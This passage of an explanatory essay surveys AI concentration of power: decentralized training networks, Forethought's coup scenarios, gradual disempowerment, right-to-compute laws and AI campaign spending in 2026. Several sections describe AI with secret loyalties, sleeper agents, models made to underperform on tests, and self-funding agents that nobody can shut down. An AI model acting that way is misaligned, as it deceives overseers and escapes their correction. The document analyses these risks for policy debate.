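Nobody can recall Covenant-72B now that its weights are public, whereas a company that sells access to a model can retrain it or switch it off for everyone. Covenant AI could have intervened during training, since it had designed the run and the validator selected which contributions to accept. Decentralists would want to remove these central points of control, but they also allowed someone to stop the training.

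A network without such parts may have "no obvious point of accountability or intervention", according to Kryś and colleagues. They report that people who work on decentralized AI know about this problem but have not solved it.

Pluralis's approach could prevent anyone from keeping a private copy of the model if no participant has the complete weights. The participants could then correct the model for all its users at once, or shut it down if enough of them left. But they would have to agree to either step while the model was earning them money. If the network made such decisions by stake, as Bittensor does for its scores, a few large holders could block a correction or shutdown that everyone else wanted.

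The payment systems do not reward safety either. Both Covenant AI's validator and the Teutonic contest measured how well a model predicts text, so a change that improved a model's predictions could have earned its author tokens even if it also made the model more dangerous. The web page for Teutonic-I includes the warning that "no safety alignment is documented." A network could also pay validators to run safety tests, but the validators with the most stake would then decide what counts as safe.

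In their survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, academic and industry researchers Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about the tools than about the networks. Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware can show that a computer ran the program its owner claims, which would make AI systems harder to tamper with. The researchers found that mainstream AI developers had not really adopted decentralized governance, and that supporters of decentralized AI still needed to compare its costs rigorously with those of centralized services. They also warn about AI agents that nobody can stop. An agent with its own cryptocurrency would not need a bank account, and if a network sold computing power to anyone with tokens, the agent could keep paying for the machines it runs on.

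In 2015 Altman hoped that many AIs of similar strength would keep a dangerous one in check. The crypto networks cannot yet test this, because their models are too weak to restrain a frontier system and probably too weak to cause a catastrophe. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralized AI is good overall, but they think governments may not need to intervene if it stays well behind the frontier and good defences are available. The networks' founders want to close that gap. If they succeed, their models will be better able to counter a monopoly, but leaving them unsupervised will be harder to justify.

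## Safety researchers on AI-enabled coups, 2025

Decentralists often accuse safety-focused organisations of worrying about rogue machines while ignoring the people who will own them. That accusation was already too harsh in 2023, when Hendrycks and colleagues discussed concentration of power in the malicious-use chapter of a long survey. But the discussion was brief, and most work on catastrophic risk at the time dealt with engineered plagues, hacking and AI that escapes control.

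Three long publications in the first four months of 2025 were mainly about the loss of power. One of them, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), came from within the safety field. Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, who wrote it with Rose Hadshar, did most of the research while working for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the research on AI risk. They describe some of the dangers of very advanced AI as "understudied", so the decentralists had a point about what the field had focused on.

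### Replacing the people a coup needs

Nobody has ever been able to seize a country alone. Soldiers have to occupy the capital, officials have to carry out the new ruler's orders, and workers have to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies. Forethought thinks this is because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too.

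AI systems that obey one person could replace all these people. Forethought is describing AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and political strategy, and that can control robots. Such systems would be far more capable than any that existed in April 2025.

Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, and each has a 90 per cent chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, all 100 will agree about once in 38,000 attempts. A hundred copies of one AI model would probably all respond the same way, so a plotter who could get one to cooperate could probably get them all. Real officers do not decide independently, since many join a coup because they think it has already won. Needing their cooperation therefore gives less protection than the calculation implies, but replacing them with identical AI systems would remove most of that protection.

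Forethought does not expect AI systems to obey a leader unconditionally by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law. In one of its scenarios, an army hurries to replace soldiers with robots during a confrontation with a rival country. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but do not settle which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots follow some illegal orders. A coup would not require a fully automated army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep the other troops from intervening.

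A company might seize power without the army's robots. In another scenario, the government tries to break up a firm that has automated its own factories, and the chief executive orders them to build thousands of small armed drones.

### Hidden loyalties and exclusive access

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its users but works for somebody else. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies most likely to create one. A chief executive who had replaced human researchers with obedient AI could tell it to build a secret loyalty into the next model. Each model could then pass the loyalty on to its successor, and an army could eventually buy one of these models. Researchers have already trained simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. In 2025 it would have been very hard to build a secret loyalty into a well-known model without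 colleagues noticing, but replacing those colleagues with AI would remove that protection.

Decentralists usually measure concentration by counting companies, but Forethought also considers who controls the AI within each company. Many employees can now use a company's most capable models before the public can, because they need them for their work. Once AI does the research, a few executives could be the only people with access. A country with ten competing AI companies could then still have only ten people in control of its most powerful systems. Executives might also order a model to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

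A coup also makes misalignment more dangerous. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotter would have to trust the AI to take power and could not easily use other people to control it. If the AI was secretly misaligned, the plotter would have done most of the work of an AI takeover. An attempt at tyranny could therefore lead to runaway AI, although decentralists and safety researchers often discuss the two as alternatives.

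### What would stop a coup

Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. Outside auditors would search for such loyalties with access to a model's internal workings, its training data and preferably its code. Security measures would have to restrain even a developer's most senior executives. No single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup, and autonomous weapons would have a remote off-switch that did not depend on the AI's judgement.

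Armies would also buy from several suppliers. Suppose three companies each provide a third of an army's robots, and each company has an independent 10 per cent chance of being secretly compromised. There is a 0.1 per cent chance that all three are compromised, but about a 27 per cent chance that at least one is. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if the loyal robots can stop the disloyal ones. It also fails if all three companies used the same firm's AI to design their robots, which is why Forethought wants suppliers to use AI from independent developers.

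An obvious objection is that anyone powerful enough to stage a coup could remove the safeguards first. Forethought replies that some safeguards, such as the terms of a contract between a company and a government, need another party's consent to change. It also thinks many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and it hopes that powerful people will support strong safeguards while none of them knows who will end up with the most power. This hope is the weakest part of the reply, because the leaders of a company that is clearly ahead will have a fairly good idea of who that will be.

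Deciding when an AI should disobey is also difficult. Two branches of government may disagree about what the law requires and each give orders. The committee could seize power if the AI defers to one, but someone might find a loophole if the AI relies on its own reading of the rules. Forethought has no complete answer and recommends testing the rules against as many strange cases as possible.

Anthropic included some of these ideas in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes how the model should behave. Under it, Claude must never help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have traditionally needed, and to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people gained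 it fairly, whether courts or elections can check it, and whether they use it openly.

The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and some specialised models do not fully fit it. It also tells Claude not to resist retraining, even if the company's official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct, although Claude may then stop helping. This is reasonable for safety, because a model could be wrong about the misconduct and people would need to correct it. But it means Anthropic's leaders could train the prohibition out of a future model, and only other people, such as employees, auditors or regulators, could prevent that.

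### Losing power without a plot

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humanity could lose control without a coup or a sudden leap in AI. They begin by observing that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because both depend on people's work. That dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

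In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies need workers, and the wages they pay create customers. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies need fewer workers, and wages support less consumer spending. Governments would also depend less on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. This can happen without anyone wanting it, because a company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that does not, and a country that does the same may fall behind its rivals.

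In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live well on shares or a basic income but have lost most of their influence over where the economy is going. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses have outbid them for land and energy. Making each AI system faithful to its owner would not solve the problem, since the owners would face the same competition. Regulation might, but the companies that profit from automation could use their growing wealth to lobby against it. The researchers say nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

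Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument by analogy with oil. A government funded by taxes has more reason to build schools than one funded by oil, because educated people earn more and pay more tax. Drago and Laine fear that governments funded by revenue from AI will have no economic reason to invest in people, and that AI, unlike oil, will not run out.

The record of oil states is more mixed than the term "resource curse" suggests. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, think rulers share oil money when staying in power requires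 it. This makes the analogy with AI more worrying, because a ruler with automated police would have less to fear from angry citizens.

Norway also became rich from oil and remained a democracy. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies avoided the damage. If the same is true of AI, countries need to strengthen their institutions before the AI revenue arrives. But even the worst oil state needs some people to run the wells and guard its rulers, so there is no historical example of a government that needs nobody.

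Both accounts may also make the process look smoother than it would be. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, finds that they assume technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could instead lead to strikes, a collapse in demand or a government elected to stop automation. Any of these might slow AI down while people still have enough power to act.

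### Two sets of remedies

Drago and Laine are closer to the decentralists than Forethought is. They accept that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but think locking down the laboratories is the most likely way to cause the intelligence curse. They reject, among other plans, a proposal from the campaign group PauseAI for a global body that would decide when anyone could train a model with more than a billion parameters. They prefer the kind of defensive technology Buterin recommends, and AI that ordinary people own and control.

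The researchers also give people who care about liberty a reason to work on safety. They expect governments to respond to a large AI-enabled attack by taking emergency powers and keeping them, so they argue that anyone who fears such powers should try hardest to prevent the attack. Their proposals include compulsory identity checks on customers who order synthetic DNA, which many libertarians would dislike.

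The table compares the remedies that safety researchers tend to favour with those that decentralists tend to favour.

| Remedy | What it could prevent | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Secret loyalties | Auditors may have weaker AI than the company they inspect, and small developers may struggle to pay |
| Shared oversight | One person controlling the strongest systems | The overseers could collude or keep newcomers out |
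| Logs and joint approval for risky uses | Secret preparations for a coup | Records of what people do with AI could become a tool of surveillance |
| Open weights | Dependence on a company that can cut users off | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |
| Many developers | One company or government winning everything | Competition may push them to skip tests and replace people |
| Personal AI | People losing their privacy and economic value | Someone with more computing power can run far more copies |

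These lists agree on a good deal. Forethought advises governments to avoid putting all frontier AI into one national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, and Drago and Laine reject such projects outright. Both groups want better defences against hackers and think useful AI should reach many people. The Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in 2023, interviewed Drago in *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). Drago has a commercial interest in the subject because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which works on AI that protects its users' privacy.

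The disagreement is clearest over who should have access to a dangerous capability. The risk of a coup is greatest if one person has it, and the risk of terrorism is greatest if everyone does. Forethought therefore recommends an intermediate number of holders that varies with the capability:

- The public should usually have AI that gives strategic and political advice, since a leader who alone had it could outmanoeuvre everyone else.
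- People who protect critical systems should get hacking tools first, under supervision, and others later.
- Several branches of government should oversee military AI, which should not spread widely.

A decentralist could object that the "trusted" parties would be another licensed elite. Forethought's list is broader than that suggests, and includes opposition politicians, foreign governments and, for some capabilities, journalists, but somebody still has to decide who is on it. The compromise also depends on the trusted parties being willing to expose one another, which is more likely if they have different interests.

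Publishing model weights would protect against a coup less than supporters hope. It keeps people from depending entirely on one company and lets outsiders search a model for hidden loyalties. However, a coup would probably rely on unreleased models, and open models a few months behind would be a poor defence against them if AI was improving quickly. But a rule that kept all capable models inside a few companies would make it easier for an executive to gain exclusive access. The 2026 argument between Buterin and Alexander over whether a careful company should try to stay ahead arises from the same difficulty.

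The three publications disagree most about competition between many developers as a remedy. It makes a coup harder, because rivals can check each other's systems and supply the government with alternatives. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition forces companies and countries to hand decisions to AI. A thousand separately owned firms could replace their workers as thoroughly as one monopoly could. Decentralists can answer that widespread ownership of productive AI would at least give people an income and some say, but achieving that is harder than giving everyone access to a chatbot.

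Drago and Laine hope to gain time by building AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them. In April 2025 they noted that, on current trends, AI would need almost seven years to complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent accuracy, though they thought breakthroughs were very likely to shorten this. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, AI would reach 50 per cent accuracy on such tasks in about ten months. Reaching 80 per cent will take longer, and both forecasts mostly concern well-defined software work, but the period in which people can earn influence by working alongside AI now looks much shorter.

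Drago and Laine concede that how widely to spread AI depends on how fast it can improve itself, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about in 2008. They think AI will most likely improve itself slowly enough for wide access to help people resist a rogue system.

### Do people disagree about values?

If the two camps disagree only because they value freedom and survival differently, better evidence will not bring them together. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of such disputes in a collection of interviews. They released the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. The revised version covers the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview programme popular with technologists, from April 2018 to March 2026.

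The researchers used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, and the chain of reasoning behind each. Two models worked separately, and a third compared their results with the source and produced a final version. It labelled every premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief or a value. In about three-quarters of the arguments, speakers had left premises unstated, and the models filled these in. Two human reviewers checked 200 chains and had no reservations about 196 of them.

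To study existential risk, Koçak and colleagues paired 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the pairs. The researchers then used the models to identify root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the others were settled. On average, 40 per cent of these were about causes, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about current facts and 11 per cent about values.

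One of the pairs is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread so quickly that nobody gains a lasting advantage, and thinks many good AIs could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy replies that an existential disaster offers no second chance. Their disagreement resembles the one between OpenAI's founders and Scott Alexander in 2015.

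The other debates differed somewhat. Guests who disagreed about jobs mostly made different forecasts. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, but there were too few conclusions to be sure. Podcast guests are also an unusual group, and they may not reveal their real reasons in an interview.

Koçak and colleagues did not examine disputes over concentrated power, where values could matter more. Nearly everyone opposes both coups and extinction, so a debate about whether either will happen can be about causes and forecasts. But choosing a policy can mean weighing tyranny against extinction, as Alexander did in 2015, and people who share all his forecasts may weigh the two outcomes differently.

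## Right-to-compute laws and campaign money, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Montana became the first American state to declare a right to compute. Forethought's researchers, who were warning about AI-enabled coups at the time, wanted checks on the companies that own powerful AI, but Montana's legislators were more worried that governments might stop people from owning or using computers. Libertarian policy institutes soon promoted the same law in other states, and investors who shared the legislators' concern put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 elections.

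### Montana's act

The sponsor, state senator Daniel Zolnikov, had already passed a law in 2023 protecting Bitcoin miners from "undue discrimination", according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Governor Greg Gianforte signed Zolnikov's broader bill on 16 April 2025.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) finds that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression include a right to own and use technological tools. Any government restriction on the private ownership or lawful use of "computational resources" must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This standard, called strict scrutiny, is the hardest test that American courts apply.

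If a county required a licence for any home server above a certain power, it would have to show that the licence served an interest "of the highest order" in protecting the public, and that no milder measure would be enough. Courts usually apply a much weaker test to economic rules, upholding them if a legislature could have had a reasonable purpose.

The act's list of compelling interests includes stopping fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes that are knowingly distributed, and dealing with nuisances from data centres. The list is not exhaustive, so the state could argue that preventing an AI-assisted plague is also a compelling interest. "Computational resources" covers almost everything used in computing, from sensors to cryptography, and the act protects a company's data centre as well as a student's laptop.

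The right is weaker than it sounds because it binds only state and local government, and a later legislature can repeal it or make an exception, as with any ordinary law. The test applies to a restriction "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights", but the wording leaves unclear whether every restriction on computing does so or whether a challenger must prove it each time, so a court would have to decide.

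Anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of recognised guidance. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The duty begins only after the system is in use, and the act sets no penalty for ignoring it and does not require anyone to show the policy to an official. The duty applies only to AI that plays a substantial part in a "consequential decision", a term the act does not define.

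According to Digital Policy Alert, the original bill would have required infrastructure operators to be able to shut the AI down and return to human control, and to review their risk policies every year. Legislators removed the shutdown requirement, so the final act requires less of operators. They also dropped an earlier version's limit, which allowed restrictions on computing only for "public health or safety", so the government now has more grounds for restricting it.

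### The model bill in other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state legislators, has its own *Right to Compute Act*, which is nearly identical to Montana's, according to Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket*. In March 2026, ALEC promoted the bill in a toolkit of seven AI proposals, as Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026) reported.

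Right-to-compute laws have not spread far, despite Gizmodo's headline, and Montana was apparently still the only state with one in late 2026. New Hampshire came closest to adopting one. A House committee there backed a bill 15 to 0, and the full House passed it in March 2026. The bill then went to "interim study" and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). The House had already killed a proposal to put the right into the state's constitution. An Ohio committee approved an amended bill in June 2026, eleven months after its introduction, but the full Ohio House had not passed it by August. South Carolina legislators introduced a similar bill, and one in Idaho failed in committee.

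In Gizmodo, critics compared these bills to "right-to-work" laws, which supporters present as protecting individuals although they also help employers. The critics fear the bills will mainly benefit large companies whose data centres towns can no longer regulate. Montana's exception for nuisances partly addresses this concern. A town could still act against noise, but it might have to defend a general ban on new data centres under strict scrutiny.

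### The libertarian case

Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology, explain the reasoning behind the bills. They think people should be free to compute unless the government has a strong and specific reason to stop them. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, so they want the law to punish harmful conduct rather than restrict computing power. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* similarly argues that the government, not the citizen, should carry the burden of proof.

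Barkley and Chinault accept that California's SB 1047 was aimed at the largest developers, but they object to the precedent. A state that can set a threshold for computing power can later lower it until it covers a family's home server. They also fear that limits on what people may own would leave them dependent on centralized cloud companies. This fear is the most decentralist part of their argument, but the bills do little to support it. The bills limit what governments can do to computer owners, which benefits the owner of a hundred thousand chips far more than the owner of one.

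The weakness of punishing only conduct is that punishment comes after the harm. This works tolerably for fraud, where a court can order compensation, but badly for a disaster that kills thousands of people or an attacker who does not expect to survive. Strict scrutiny does not forbid preventive rules, but a state would have to defend them before a disaster could show they were needed.

*Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a June 2023 paper by Adam Thierer of the free-market think tank R Street Institute, makes the related argument that global control of AI is unwise and unlikely to work. Thierer argues that many countries would refuse to join a ban or a pause, and that "no major global power is going to preemptively tie its hands" while its adversaries advance. He also thinks that enforcing a ban on countries that refused could lead to war, and that an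 authority strong enough to control the world's computing would be a more certain danger than the superintelligence it was supposed to prevent.

These two objections partly conflict, because nobody needs to fear living under a global authority that the great powers will never agree to create. Thierer can answer that the attempt would still do harm, because governments could build up surveillance and licensing at home without restraining anyone abroad.

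Thierer (2023) recommends constant communication between governments, developers and professional bodies, and accepts that treaties can help against some malicious uses, as they have with nuclear and chemical weapons. He relies heavily on "soft law", meaning voluntary standards and codes of conduct. Soft law suits a field that changes every few months, but it has the same problem with defectors that he finds in treaties, and fewer ways to deal with them. His comparison with past arms control also leaves out the scarce chips that compute governance relies on, which inspectors could count.

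### Fairshake's method

While policy institutes drafted bills, cryptocurrency companies used campaign money to try to influence the lawmakers who would vote on them. Fairshake is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Most of its money for the 2024 elections came from the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and from Andreessen Horowitz.

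According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Fairshake raises an enormous fund, spends some of it to punish candidates who want to regulate the cryptocurrency industry, and gives to friendly candidates in both parties. Its advertisements seldom mentioned cryptocurrency, since few voters cared about it. In 2024 the committee spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who was sceptical of the industry. When Brown lost, it announced that he would be leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts".

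A single defeat like Brown's can influence many other politicians, because a senator who sees a colleague lose may drop a bill even if the committee spends nothing on the senator's own race. The committee therefore needs a reputation for winning, and Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 91 per cent of its races in 2024.

A committee's win rate depends mostly on which races it enters. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 of the 2026 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races it entered. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to losing candidates. The industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

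### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million and a plan much like Fairshake's. Its two leaders were Josh Vlasto, a former aide to Democratic politicians who also worked for Fairshake, and Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist. It has one arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. The campaign warned about power in the hands of a few regulators, but got most of its own money from three households. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

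The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models similar to California's SB 53. Bores was running in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. The advertisements against him focused on his former job at Palantir and the company's work for the immigration police, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's donors.

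Public First, a rival network that wants binding rules for frontier developers, supported Bores. Much of its money comes from Anthropic and its staff. According to Sataua, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts their combined spending at $21.3 million. Outside groups spent over $40 million in all, more than in any other House primary that year.

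Bores came second. But Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had beaten the author of a safety law without getting an opponent of safety laws elected. If the group hoped to frighten other legislators, they could also conclude from the result that AI safety was a popular campaign subject. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

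After the primaries, Leading the Future became cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had $34 million left. Sledge's sources blamed public anger about data centres and jobs. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The November results

| Network | Main donors | Aim | Result in November 2026 |
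|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Light regulation and one national law | Lost close races in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won safe seats and one contested seat in Florida |
| Public First | Anthropic and its staff | Binding rules for frontier developers | Most of its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Making the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | All 10 candidates they opposed lost |

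The table follows Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026) and Sataua. The most expensive close race was the Senate race in South Carolina. According to press reports, Leading the Future and an allied committee spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham, but Gage found only $3.2 million in official filings. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points.

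According to Gage's figures, groups that favoured regulation spent $44.4 million on candidates, while the other side spent $27.9 million. One of the winning candidates Public First backed was Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and will now be able to propose federal laws.

The results don't clearly show what voters thought of AI policy, because 2026 was a very good year for Democrats, who won control of Congress and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Public First's record provides a rough test, since the group had the same goals in both parties. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI safety, the Republicans it backed should have done about as well as the Democrats, but they did much worse. The perfect record of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together is also less impressive given that almost all of their targets were Republicans.

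The local votes on data centres are better evidence of what people thought, because they didn't involve a candidate's party. Voters opposed the industry on 40 of 41 measures across ten states. But they were voting on electricity bills, noise and land as well as AI, and none of the measures was about catastrophic risk.

The alliances did not follow the expected lines. In Nebraska, Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million against the challenger to Senator Pete Ricketts, and Public First also supported Ricketts. Chris Larsen co-founded Ripple, one of Fairshake's main funders, but paid for a group allied with Public First. According to Gage's summary, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together believe the problem with AI is who controls it. They are worried about control by Andreessen, who could describe the problem the same way but with regulators in mind.

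### One rule or fifty

Leading the Future's main demand was pre-emption, meaning a national law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject. Its committees wanted to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who pushed them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Republican governors, state attorneys general of both parties and child safety campaigners objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

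President Trump tried another way on 11 December 2025, by signing an executive order. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. He asked officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

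A single national rule is an odd cause for people who want to disperse power, as it was in the fight over SB 1047. Hayek's argument about local knowledge applies to legislation too, and a national rule lets lobbyists concentrate their efforts in one place.

Supporters of pre-emption reply that fifty conflicting laws favour the companies with the most lawyers. If complying with one state's law costs $100,000 a year, complying with fifty unrelated laws would cost $5 million, which is trivial for Google but more than a start-up could pay. If nine-tenths of each later law repeats the first, the total falls to $590,000. The main laws on frontier models have so far been close to this second case. New York amended the RAISE Act to resemble SB 53, and both spare companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The complaint applies more strongly to state laws on how businesses use AI, which nearly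 40 states had passed or were considering, according to Gizmodo.

A second reply is that one state's rules affect people in other states. A developer publishes one model for the whole country, so it will usually follow the strictest large state, and Californians then decide what a company in Texas may release. On this view, pre-emption protects people from lawmakers they cannot vote out. Andreessen Horowitz has proposed that the federal government regulate how companies develop models and that states punish harmful uses within their borders.

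Libertarians can also say that they want to disperse power to individuals, and that a state legislature restricting a programmer is no better than Congress doing it. This makes their position consistent, and it explains why many of the same people support right-to-compute bills in the states and pre-emption in Washington. The 2025 moratorium followed this pattern, as it would have spared state laws that removed obstacles to AI. But their position is then a defense of deregulation by whichever level of government will deliver it. A decentralist who fears companies as much as governments would want states to keep the power to act when Congress does nothing.

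Taking AI regulation away from the states also carries a practical risk. The next Congress could replace a light national rule with a heavy one, and nobody would be able to move to a freer state.

### Accusations about money

In October 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was to blame for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

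Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic preferred a national standard and had supported SB 53 only because Congress was slow. He pointed to the bill's exemption for smaller companies and said start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense.

Amodei's argument about SB 53 is stronger than Sacks's, because a company that wanted to shut out start-ups would be unlikely to support a law that exempts them and applies to itself. Sacks could still be right about the longer run, if disclosure laws get legislators used to regulating models and stricter laws follow. Sacks had interests of his own, too. The *New York Times* reported that November that he had kept stakes in hundreds of technology companies that his policies might help. He denied that this was a conflict of interest.

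Another accusation concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money and has made AI risk one of its priorities. *Politico* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding a programme that placed AI advisers in congressional offices. Critics said this gave one billionaire's worries privileged access to Congress and helped AI companies with ties to the foundation. The Horizon Institute, which ran the programme, denied steering the advisers towards any agenda. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) places the alarm about AI alongside earlier "technopanics", intense public, political and academic reactions to new technologies.

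The funding is real and had much to do with how quickly the subject reached Congress. The accusation is weaker when critics use it to explain everyone who wants regulation. Teachers' unions helped pay for Guardrails Alliance, and the voters who rejected data centres knew about their electricity bills without hearing from a foundation.

OpenAI suspected that another billionaire, Elon Musk, was funding some of its critics. During its lawsuit with him, it subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode, a sponsor of SB 1047, and asked whether he was paying them. Encode said he was not, and accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics.

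The money in both campaign networks is hard to trace through their accounts. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's reporting, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that none of it went to elections. Such a gift can still help fund campaigns, because covering a group's other costs leaves more of its remaining money for them.

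### The White House Accord and three bills

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

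OpenAI and Anthropic thus accepted the same commitments after their executives financed opposite sides of the election. California legislators had dropped outside audits, among other duties, between SB 1047 and SB 53. The accord fits Thierer's preference for soft law because signing is voluntary. But decentralists have reason to watch the standards closely, because six of the world's richest companies are negotiating them with the White House. If Congress later makes the standards compulsory, smaller developers will have to follow rules they had no part in writing.

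By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. They differ in what else they demand:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
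- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Going by the two groups' stated aims, Public First should find more to like here than Leading the Future. Schiff's approval rule is the "permission slip" that Barkley and Chinault warn about, and Montana's act would not protect against it because the act does not bind the federal government. The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act is closer to what Buterin recommends, but it comes with far more central supervision than he would like.

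Leading the Future's donors asked for one national rule in place of fifty, but the three bills would add a national regulator without overriding stronger state laws. The donors can still offer to accept some federal oversight in return for pre-emption, but from January 2027 they will have to bargain with a Democratic Congress.

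## The open-source coalition, from the EU AI Act to the 2026 open-weights letter

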